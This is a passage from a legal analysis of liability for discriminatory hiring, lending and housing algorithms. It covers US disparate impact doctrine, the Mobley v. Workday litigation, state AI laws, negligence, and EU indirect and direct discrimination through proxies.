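The opinion on Title VII binds the EEOC, which asked for it, but not courts, states or private plaintiffs, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Other federal agencies may follow it. OPM, the government's personnel agency, cited it when removing references to the *Uniform Guidelines* from federal hiring rules. But the opinion cannot repeal a statute or overrule *Griggs*.

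Courts do not have to defer to the EEOC either. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The Office cites this ruling against the EEOC's old guidelines, but the ruling applies equally to the commission's new position and to the change in Regulation B.

An employer that relies on the opinion therefore takes a risk. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says employers can still be liable under Title VII, and predicts that litigants will use the Office's arguments to challenge the doctrine in court. A ruling that accepts those arguments would matter far more than the opinion.

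### Who can still bring a federal case

Private plaintiffs can sue over disparate impact under some federal statutes but not others:

| Area | Position of federal agencies | Can an affected person sue over disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, under Title VII | The EEOC no longer pursues these claims | Yes |
| Age discrimination in employment | The EEOC no longer pursues these claims | Yes, but some appeals courts exclude job applicants |
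| Housing, including home loans | HUD has proposed removing its regulations | Yes |
| Other credit | The consumer bureau no longer uses disparate impact | Uncertain, as the Supreme Court has not decided |
| Programmes that take federal money, under Title VI | Several departments have removed their rules | No |

Title VI is the exception because of *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. Until recently, federal agencies could still enforce their own rules against disparate impact. Once an agency removes its rule, neither it nor a private plaintiff can bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VI. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* points out that a disparity can still serve as evidence of intent, but that would help little against a model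 like the health-care algorithm, which nobody seems to have designed to exclude Black patients.

A rejected mortgage applicant can bring a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home financing, even if the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow one. Someone refused an unsecured personal loan, such as those Upstart's models assess, cannot use the Fair Housing Act.

Job applicants can still sue, but losing the EEOC's help is a serious setback. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, and can sue once it closes the charge. The EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, whereas private plaintiffs usually have to get past a motion to dismiss before they can get those records. These cases are also less attractive to lawyers because a successful applicant may win back pay or a court order, but not compensation for distress.

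### State enforcement

State agencies could replace some of the lost federal enforcement. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), a civil rights group, reported that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 promising to keep enforcing civil rights laws in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate impact liability in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled.

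Some states have written disparate impact into their own statutes, and some have formally adopted the *Uniform Guidelines*, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. In those states, the four-fifths rule and the standards for validating a test could survive withdrawal by the EEOC. A developer that sells one screener nationwide would still have reason to test it against both.

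The federal government may try to prevent states from enforcing disparate impact liability. Executive Order 14281 told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws. In March 2026, 15 states and the District of Columbia sued HUD over guidance that they say makes funding for state and local housing agencies conditional on limiting protections that go beyond federal law. National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026) describes the complaint.

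Employers may also use the Office's constitutional argument to challenge state laws, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* notes. If the federal government may not push employers to decide by race, a state may not either. But federal courts must generally accept how a state's highest court interprets that state's statutes. If that court had held that a state law covers unintentional disparities, a federal judge who agreed with the Office could not read the law more narrowly and would have to decide whether it was unconstitutional.

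## When the developer is liable under United States law

Applicants whom the résumé screener rejected can sue the employer that used it. They may prefer to sue the developer, which chose the target, holds the records and could correct the model for every employer at once. But most civil rights statutes apply to particular kinds of organisation, and Congress wrote them before anyone sold software to sort job applicants. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and trade unions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers creditors, which the rules under the Act define as anyone who regularly participates in a credit decision. The Fair Housing Act is broader because it mostly bans conduct, such as refusing to rent a home or otherwise making one unavailable, and does not limit the ban to landlords. A developer is therefore liable under these statutes only if a court treats part of the decision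 as the developer's own.

### The claim against Workday

The leading case began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in a federal court in California. Many employers collect job applications through Workday's web pages, and its software helps them sort the applicants. Mobley has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and had worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Some employers also required a personality test, and he argued that people with depression are likely to do worse on it.

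The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a summary in a database of civil rights cases, the complaint did not support his claim that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent. He then filed a fuller version, and the EEOC backed him when Workday tried again to end the case, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported.

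### An agent, but not an employment agency

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let most of the second complaint in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* go ahead. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it found candidates for employers, as the statutes require.

Lin accepted that Workday could be an agent. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Several appeals courts had held outside companies liable when employers delegated to them tasks that employers traditionally do themselves. In one of those cases, *Spirt* (1982), the company had calculated pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Lin reasoned that employers traditionally reject applicants themselves, and that it makes no difference whether an outside company does this with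 software or with staff reading résumés.

This does not make every software company an agent. Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort its workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria.

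By this test, the developer of the résumé screener is probably an agent, because the model learned its own rule for scoring applicants. A company that supplied only a form on which the employer could set an age limit, like the limit iTutorGroup allegedly used, probably would not be an agent. Many products fall between these two. A developer could try to reduce its risk of liability by letting customers configure more of the system, even if they understand the consequences less well than the developer does.

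Workday replied that the word "agent" makes employers liable for their agents but does not make the agents themselves liable. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that supervisors are not personally liable. Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late and that the argument was wrong anyway. The Ninth Circuit had wanted to protect people with limited resources and assumed that employers control their supervisors closely. Neither reason applies to a large software company whose customers allegedly do not control its algorithms.

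Lin also asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers who buy it don't know it does this. The lawyer conceded that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. Apparently, then, nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent. This is the best argument for her reading, because an employer could otherwise escape the law by handing a decision to a company that the law does not cover. But this is the ruling of a single trial judge, and other courts are free to disagree.

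Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. She let his disparate impact claims proceed even though he had no selection rates. She thought the number of rejections, their timing and his allegations about biased training data made it plausible that the software had rejected him for something other than his qualifications.

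### One policy or thousands of decisions

Mobley next asked to bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants. Age discrimination cases use a procedure called a collective action, in which each person must choose to join. In the first stage, the judge decides, mainly from the complaint, whether to notify people who might have the same claim. In the second, after the parties exchange evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the group.

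Lin approved the first stage on 16 May 2025. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". They belong only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and the result was something other than a recommendation to hire. Workday must also have sent that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

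Workday argued that its customers' decisions had too little in common, because employers can switch its AI features on or off and a feature may affect older applicants at one company but not at another. Lin answered that the AI recommendation system was a "unified policy", so whether it disadvantages people over 40 is a single question with the same answer for the whole group, even if the effect varies between employers. This reasoning also helps applicants meet the requirement to identify a particular practice.

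Workday also denied that it recommends anyone. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" rating could count as denying a recommendation, but left the two sides to work out which ratings would count.

Members did not have to show they were qualified for the jobs. Lin held that having to compete on unequal terms is itself an injury, and is enough for an applicant to seek an order changing the system. Anyone who wants damages may have to prove more. Workday warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin replied that the group's definition would exclude many of them, and that the number of people allegedly harmed was no reason not to inform them.

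In July 2025 she added applicants assessed by HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday got when it bought another company. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but she left that argument for the second stage.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday then argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. The full benches of two other federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had taken that view. Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026, HR Dive (2026) reported. Workday had cited the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision to argue that she should not rely on the EEOC's interpretation of the Act, but Lin replied that a judge may still find an agency's long-held view persuasive.

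Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, plays down the March order, pointing out that courts have allowed such claims for years and that the plaintiffs could amend the claims they lost. But the age ruling matters to this case because, if the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court eventually sides with the other two appeals courts, the whole age collective will lose its disparate impact claim, however strong its statistics. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

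By then three other named plaintiffs had joined Mobley, and the case included claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. On 22 June Lin allowed those claims to proceed, even for people who live and apply for work outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which California's highest court held that a business acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in discrimination. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove that Workday's customers broke the law.

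That ruling could matter more than the federal one for developers based in California. It gives applicants across the country a claim that does not depend on how federal courts read "agent" or on the Justice Department's narrow view of Title VII.

The June ruling also allowed a disability claim based on proxies. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that hiring algorithms can detect medical leave and work patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives employment gaps as an example. The résumé screener's use of career gaps could therefore lead to a disability claim as well as a race claim. Lin rejected two other additions because the plaintiffs did not have permission to make them. These were a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as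 an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

### The motion to break up the collective

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. The plaintiffs had also asked the court to certify class actions, in which people are included unless they opt out, for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and moved to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of both filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027, according to both that article and Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

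Workday says it is a vendor and made none of the decisions. It says that two companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures the features itself. It also says that for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. If that is right, many of them do not meet the definition of the group, but that would not show that the AI treats older applicants fairly.

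Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data from Workday and its customers did not record it. The lack of an age analysis is a serious gap in a claim about age, though Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference Lin drew in 2024 from the number of Mobley's rejections. It does not show that the features have no effect, because most applications fail with or without them. To find out, an expert would have to compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at both sets of employers.

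So far Lin has decided only what the plaintiffs may try to prove. If their allegations are true, Workday can be liable as an agent under federal and California law. No court has found that its software disadvantages older, Black, female or disabled applicants. Workday denies that it does, saying its tools assess only qualifications and are tested for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs may not see all of that testing. In a discovery ruling, the court ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce and documents related to federal contracts, as evidence of what it knew about possible disparities. But Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* presents the same ruling as a guide to protecting bias-testing data.

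If Lin breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few would find a lawyer willing to analyse a large company's models to recover one applicant's lost wages.

### Developers in housing and advertising

Housing plaintiffs do not have to show that the developer acted as an agent. The tenant-screening company SafeRent asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss a case brought by tenants, arguing that landlords made the final decisions. In 2023 the judge let the Fair Housing Act claims proceed, and SafeRent later settled. The same year, a judge in Connecticut ruled for another tenant-screening company, CoreLogic, after a trial. In that case the landlord chose which criminal records would count against applicants and decided whom to refuse. The two outcomes are consistent if a developer's liability depends on how much of the decision it controlled. The same test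 distinguishes Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet program.

In 2022 the Justice Department used the Fair Housing Act against Meta, which was neither a landlord nor a screener of tenants, but whose software chose which Facebook users saw advertisements for homes. The department alleged that one of Meta's tools looked for users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, partly based on protected characteristics, and that the system for delivering advertisements added a further disparity. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, stopped using the tool for housing, and accepted court supervision until June 2026. The two sides settled as soon as the department sued, so no judge ruled on whether Meta had broken the law. The department has since turned against disparate impact claims and is unlikely to bring another such case on that theory.

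Online platforms have an extra defence under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects them from most claims over material that other people supply. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a 48-year-old woman alleged that Facebook had let insurers hide advertisements from women and older people. A California appeals court held that section 230 did not protect Facebook, because she was challenging the company's own targeting tools.

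### When a score is a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is unusual because Congress wrote it for companies that supply information about people to organisations that make decisions about them. It covers any business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information to report it to others for use in credit, insurance, employment or similar decisions. Credit bureaus are the best-known example, but it often covers companies that check tenants or job applicants too.

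*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in 2026, would extend this to hiring models. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collected personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked job candidates by their "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. If such a ranking is a consumer report, the employer must tell applicants about it and get their written permission before obtaining it. Before rejecting applicants because of it, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The developer must follow reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible, let applicants see the information it holds about them, and investigate anything they dispute.

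The dispute will probably depend on where the information came from. A developer whose software scores only the résumé an applicant sent to the employer can argue that it supplies a tool and the employer does the evaluating. That argument is harder to make if the developer adds facts it gathered elsewhere. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that algorithmic scores about workers could be consumer reports, but it withdrew the advice the next year, so the court will have to interpret the Act without that guidance.

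For an affected person, this claim has a large advantage over a discrimination claim, because it requires no evidence about race, sex or age. Someone who proves a wilful violation can recover between $100 and $1,000 without showing any financial loss, so a developer that scored millions of people could owe a large total. However, the Act does not forbid disparities. A developer could give every applicant a copy of an accurate report and still reject one group far more often than another.

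### The right to reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must also normally tell the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must identify what lowered the applicant's score, not just state that it was too low to qualify, even if a developer built the scoring model.

One method that the official commentary allows is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose a model adds up points for four features and the lender requires 640:

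| Feature | Applicant | Average for people just above the cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 90 | 125 | 35 |
| Missed payments | 150 | 170 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 110 | 120 | 10 |
| Income | 260 | 230 | none |
| Total | 610 | 645 | 35 |

The lender would tell this applicant that heavy use of existing credit was the main reason, followed by missed payments and a short credit history. The calculation is easy here because each feature contributes separately. In many machine-learning models the effect of one feature depends on the others, so there is no single correct way to divide up the shortfall, and reasonable methods can produce different lists. The bureau advised in 2022 that a lender may not use a model if its complexity prevents the lender from giving accurate reasons. A lender that buys its model therefore needs the developer's help to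 comply.

The reasons for a rejection help people correct mistakes and improve their chances next time, but they do little to reveal discrimination. An applicant who learns that a short credit history counted against them does not learn how often it counts against other members of their group. Rejected job applicants have no general federal right to reasons. An employer that relied on a consumer report must name the company that supplied the report, and for many applicants that would be the first sign that a developer was involved.

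### State laws written for automated decisions

Colorado was the first state to give developers a general duty to prevent discrimination. Its 2024 Act required them to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Developers also had to give deployers information about training data, limitations and testing. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act. The legislature postponed it and then repealed it before it took effect.

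The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027. It requires documentation, notice to affected people and human review, but drops the general duty of care. A developer that never compared its model's results for different groups would have risked breaking the 2024 Act even if its paperwork was complete. Much of what the new law requires is paperwork, though a good record of how a model was built and tested could later help an applicant prove a disparate impact.

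SB 26-189 also limits how far a contract can shift liability between developer and deployer. Such contracts matter because the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981) that an employer liable under Title VII has no right to make others who share the blame contribute to the cost. An employer that must pay for a screener's disparity can therefore recover the money only if its agreement with the developer, or some other law, allows it. A developer that sells to thousands of small employers can usually set the terms of that agreement in its own favor.

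Most other laws put the main duty on the deployer:

| Law | In force from | Who carries the main duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly bias audit, published results and notice |
| California, employment regulations | October 2025 | Employers and their agents | Discrimination law applies to automated systems, with records kept for four years |
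| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 2026 | Employers | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect, and notice |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | October 2026 | Employers | Use of AI is no defence to a discrimination claim |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Developers and deployers | Documentation, notice and human review |

Illinois also bans employers from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Mills calls Connecticut's provision on employer liability the strictest in any state, but it may change little in practice, because federal law has never let an employer avoid liability by blaming its software. California's regulations do the most to reach developers, because their definition of an agent includes anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through an automated system. This is close to Lin's reading of the federal statutes, but it applies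 even if her reading is wrong.

New York City's law requires an employer to have an independent auditor test its hiring tool every year and to publish the ratios between groups, but it sets no minimum ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median, which may not be the employer's cut-off. Suppose 318 of the résumé screener's 600 applicants from group A score above the median, and 182 of the 400 from group B. The rates are 53% and 45.5%, so the published ratio would be 0.86, even though the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off is 0.70.

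Enforcement has also been weak. An employer can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day, but in December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had found one breach of the law among the 32 companies they checked, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible breaches among the same companies. Applicants are poorly placed to complain because an employer that ignores the law also fails to tell them it uses such a tool.

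The federal government may challenge some of these laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it criticised Colorado's 2024 Act by name. The order cannot itself override a state statute; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In employment, Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The department would probably have to rely on that exception, using its argument that an employer discriminates when it changes a practice to alter the racial balance. That argument would be stronger against a law that penalises disparities than against one that only requires notice or documentation.

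### Negligence

An affected person who has no claim under any statute might sue the developer for negligence, the general law of careless harm. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused them a kind of harm the law compensates.

Failure to take care, known as breach, may be the easiest part. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if

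B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. A developer with test data can compare selection rates in an afternoon, and research has made the risk of a disparity well known. One that never made the comparison would struggle to call that reasonable.

Duty is a much greater obstacle. People must generally take care not to injure others physically, but they have no general duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make careless accountants liable to a lender who had relied on their audit, fearing liability "to an indeterminate class". Holding a developer liable for a screener that handles millions of applications would raise the same fear. There are exceptions, such as *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), in which California's highest court held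 a notary liable to the intended heir of a badly prepared will, partly because the whole purpose of the work was to affect that person. A screener's purpose is also to affect applicants, but its developer does not undertake to benefit them, so a court would have to extend the exception considerably.

Causation is difficult to prove. The screener rejected 316 members of group B. If it had selected group B at group A's rate, 36 of them would have advanced. Without further evidence, each of the 316 has about an 11% chance (36/316) of having lost an interview because of the disparity, and a civil court normally requires more than 50%. An expert could strengthen the evidence by rerunning the applications through the version without career gaps and identifying the 18 people it would have added. Those 18 could then prove that they had lost an interview, but perhaps not that they had lost a job.

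A disparity is also hard to treat as harm in negligence, because claimants must show that they are worse off than they would have been if the defendant had taken care. If the developer had removed the disparity by rejecting more of group A, the members of group B would have been no better off. Discrimination statutes treat unequal terms as a wrong in themselves, as Lin did when she held that Mobley's fellow applicants need not prove they were qualified. These statutes also have their own deadlines, procedures and limits on damages, and courts are reluctant to let claimants avoid them by calling the same complaint negligence. European product liability law now covers software, but it too is concerned mainly with injury and damaged property.

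A claim is more promising when the disparity leads to an ordinary physical injury, such as worsened kidney disease in a Black patient whom the health-care program passed over. The patient would still have to show that a better target would have led the hospital to offer extra care, and that the care would probably have prevented the damage. The developer would answer, as Optum did when regulators questioned its program, that the final decision belonged to a doctor.

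## European discrimination law and the duties of AI providers

A jobseeker in the European Union who is rejected by a résumé screener faces many of the same problems as an American one, but the employer has more to prove. EU discrimination law rests mainly on four directives, which each member state must turn into national law. They list six grounds: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. All six apply at work, but in housing, credit and other services the directives cover only race and sex. A lender's model that disadvantages older borrowers therefore does not break the directives, though it may break national law.

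European discrimination laws mostly hold the employer, lender or landlord responsible, regardless of who built the software. Developers have more direct duties under the AI Act, data protection law and product liability law.

### Indirect discrimination and proportionality

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. A justification must pass a test of proportionality:

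- The practice must have a legitimate aim, such as recruiting competent staff.
- It must be suitable, meaning that it does achieve the aim.
- It must be necessary, meaning that no less discriminatory option would serve the aim as well, and that the employer's need outweighs the harm to the group.

| Issue | Title VII | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | Four-fifths rule as a guideline, plus significance tests | No fixed threshold, and statistics are not essential |
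| Justification | Employer proves business necessity | Employer proves a legitimate aim and suitability |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Applicant proves that one exists | Employer proves that none would do as well |
| Weighing the employer's need against the harm | Not a separate step | Part of the test |

The screener's selection rates of 30% and 21% give a ratio of 0.70, but that figure has no special status in European law. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of British men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, did not think that gap considerable on its face, but said a less than considerable gap might be enough to suggest discrimination if it persisted for years.

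People outside the disadvantaged group can sue too. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters at least six metres up in a mainly Roma district and below two metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that a local shopkeeper who was not Roma could claim discrimination, because she had suffered the same treatment as her neighbours. A white tenant who gets a lower score from a model for living in a mainly Black district could use the same argument.

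The burden of proof on alternatives matters most for the screener. The version trained with a new random seed is as accurate as the original and has a smaller disparity, so an employer that kept the original would probably fail the test of necessity. The version that does not use career gaps makes ten more mistakes per 1,000 applicants, so the employer could argue that it is less effective, but a court could still find that avoiding those mistakes does not justify the harm to group B. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, argues that employers should also have to show reasonable efforts to remove bias. This is similar to the duty to search that Black and colleagues propose for the United States.

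Legal scholar Philipp Hacker expects most accurate models to pass the proportionality test, because people usually predict less accurately. Kelly-Lyth replies that a model can look accurate merely because it predicts the preferences of biased managers. If a model favours applicants who speak slowly, for instance, she thinks courts could require the employer to explain why slow speech suits the job, though she accepts that existing case law may not require this.

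A model may also discriminate less than the people it replaces. Suppose managers promote women at 60% of men's rate, and a scoring tool would raise that to 80%. An employer can probably justify adopting the tool if nothing less biased is available, and may lose if sued when it knows about the managers' bias and does nothing. Kelly-Lyth points out that employers usually have other options, such as training managers or giving their reviews less weight. An employer can also lose its justification for using the tool once a better option appears.

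### Shifting the burden of proof

A claimant in the EU must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none. This rule covers direct as well as indirect discrimination, whereas an American applicant who alleges disparate treatment must persuade the court that the employer intended to discriminate.

In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a Danish company had to prove its pay system was not discriminatory. The company paid men 6.85% more than women on average, and the system was too opaque for anyone to tell why. Cloisters' *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, suggests that claimants could use *Danfoss* against opaque algorithms.

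The Danish workers had average pay figures, but a customer refused a loan online has none, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*. The directives give applicants no right to obtain such figures. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected engineer could not demand information about the successful candidate, although the employer's refusal to give any could count as evidence.

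A court in Bologna applied these rules to an algorithm in December 2020, in a case three trade unions brought against the food-delivery company Deliveroo. Deliveroo ranked its riders by how reliably they turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at busy times. Riders with higher scores could book their next shifts before the others. Anyone who cancelled less than 24 hours ahead lost points whatever the reason, so a rider who joined a strike risked losing work later.

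The unions relied on the scoring rules rather than on figures showing how many strikers had lost shifts, and Deliveroo did not give the court a detailed account of how the ranking worked in practice. According to *Counterfactual fairness*, an analysis of the ruling, the trial revealed that Deliveroo used a simulation to avoid penalising riders who had an accident at work or could not use the platform because of a fault. The court concluded that the company could have taken other reasons for absence into account but had chosen to ignore them. It found indirect discrimination and ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling.

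People had written Deliveroo's rules, which made them easier to challenge than a trained model. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered a system that learns from data. Campaigners had placed job advertisements on Facebook and recorded who saw them. The Institute found that Meta's delivery system indirectly discriminated by sex, because it showed some jobs mostly to men and others mostly to women. It held Meta responsible even though Meta was not the employer. The Institute's rulings are not binding.

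### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic. It does not require intent. Except in age cases, an employer can defend it only in the few situations the directives list, such as when the job genuinely requires the characteristic.

The simplest case is a model that uses a protected characteristic openly. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against a lender that had refused a man credit for an online purchase. The lender's model awarded points for sex, age, first language and place of residence, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. He had no record of missed payments. The tribunal banned the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000.

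European law goes further than American law when a model uses a proxy. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire a pregnant woman because its insurer would not cover her leave. The Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. The US Supreme Court had taken the opposite view of pregnancy in 1976, and Congress had to amend Title VII to reverse it.

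Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that this reasoning covers some machine-learning systems. Their argument about proxies runs roughly as follows:

1. Treating someone worse because of a criterion that is inseparable from a protected characteristic is direct discrimination, whatever the intent.
2. Some of the features that models use are inseparable from a protected characteristic.
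3. An employer therefore discriminates directly if such a feature significantly lowers an applicant's score.
4. Direct discrimination generally cannot be justified, so the model's accuracy is no defence.

British courts, which developed their law alongside the EU's, call a criterion inseparable if everyone it disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule therefore disadvantaged only men, though not all of them. By the same test, a screener that deducts points for maternity leave or for attending a girls' school discriminates directly, but one that does so for any career gap does not, because men have gaps too.

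Features can also be inseparable from a protected characteristic only in combination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* gives the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither the school's name nor an applicant's age alone identifies men, but every former pupil above a certain age is male.

A developer cannot find such proxies just by looking for strong correlations. The same paper examines US census records on 48,842 people. The overall association between sex and household role is only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet nearly everyone recorded as a husband is male. Conversely, all 23 people born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but a court would probably not treat birthplace as inseparable from race, because the sample is tiny and the Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

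It is unclear how close the link must be. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice said that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require conspicuous clothing. Some people wear large signs for political reasons, so the Court did not insist on an exact match. It has not said whether an overlap of 90% or 80% would be enough, and a model with hundreds of features could contain many combinations with that much overlap.

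Adams-Prassl and colleagues also argue that a model trained on managers' prejudiced decisions discriminates directly, because it has automated their unconscious bias. This is harder to accept, because it could turn most cases of biased labels into direct discrimination, leaving an employer with no defence even if the model was less biased than its managers. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue instead that someone discriminates directly by regarding a person's protected characteristic as a reason to treat that person badly. An employer that does not know what its model has learned would not normally meet that description.

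The claim about inseparable proxies is the stronger of the two, because it follows from *Dekker* and a developer can comply by removing the feature. Bias spread across thousands of learned weights is difficult to remove completely, so a rule that allows no justification would be much harsher on developers of models with such bias. Kelly-Lyth answers that the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination was already blurred before algorithms. That is true, but it does not show whether bias of this kind is direct or indirect discrimination.

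### Groups that no statute lists

Some Dutch insurers charged more for car insurance if the customer's flat number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. An online shop might likewise raise its prices for people who use a particular web browser. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, use these examples to compare ways of writing discrimination law:

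| List of grounds | Example | Can the resident of flat 4A complain? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The EU directives | Only by linking the rule to a listed ground |
| Open | Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Yes, and there must be a good reason for the difference |
| Hybrid | Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights | Yes, if the ground is similar enough to the listed ones |

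They also imagine an electricity company whose model picks out customers who have a certain make of car, live in one postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. One in 20 of them leaves a debt, averaging €1,000, so the company demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in the group and €100 from other customers. It does this even though 95% of the group pay their bills and the average loss per member is only €50. If nine out of ten members have dark skin, they have a claim of indirect race discrimination. If the group has the same ethnic mix, ages and share of women as the whole country, its members have no discrimination claim under the directives.

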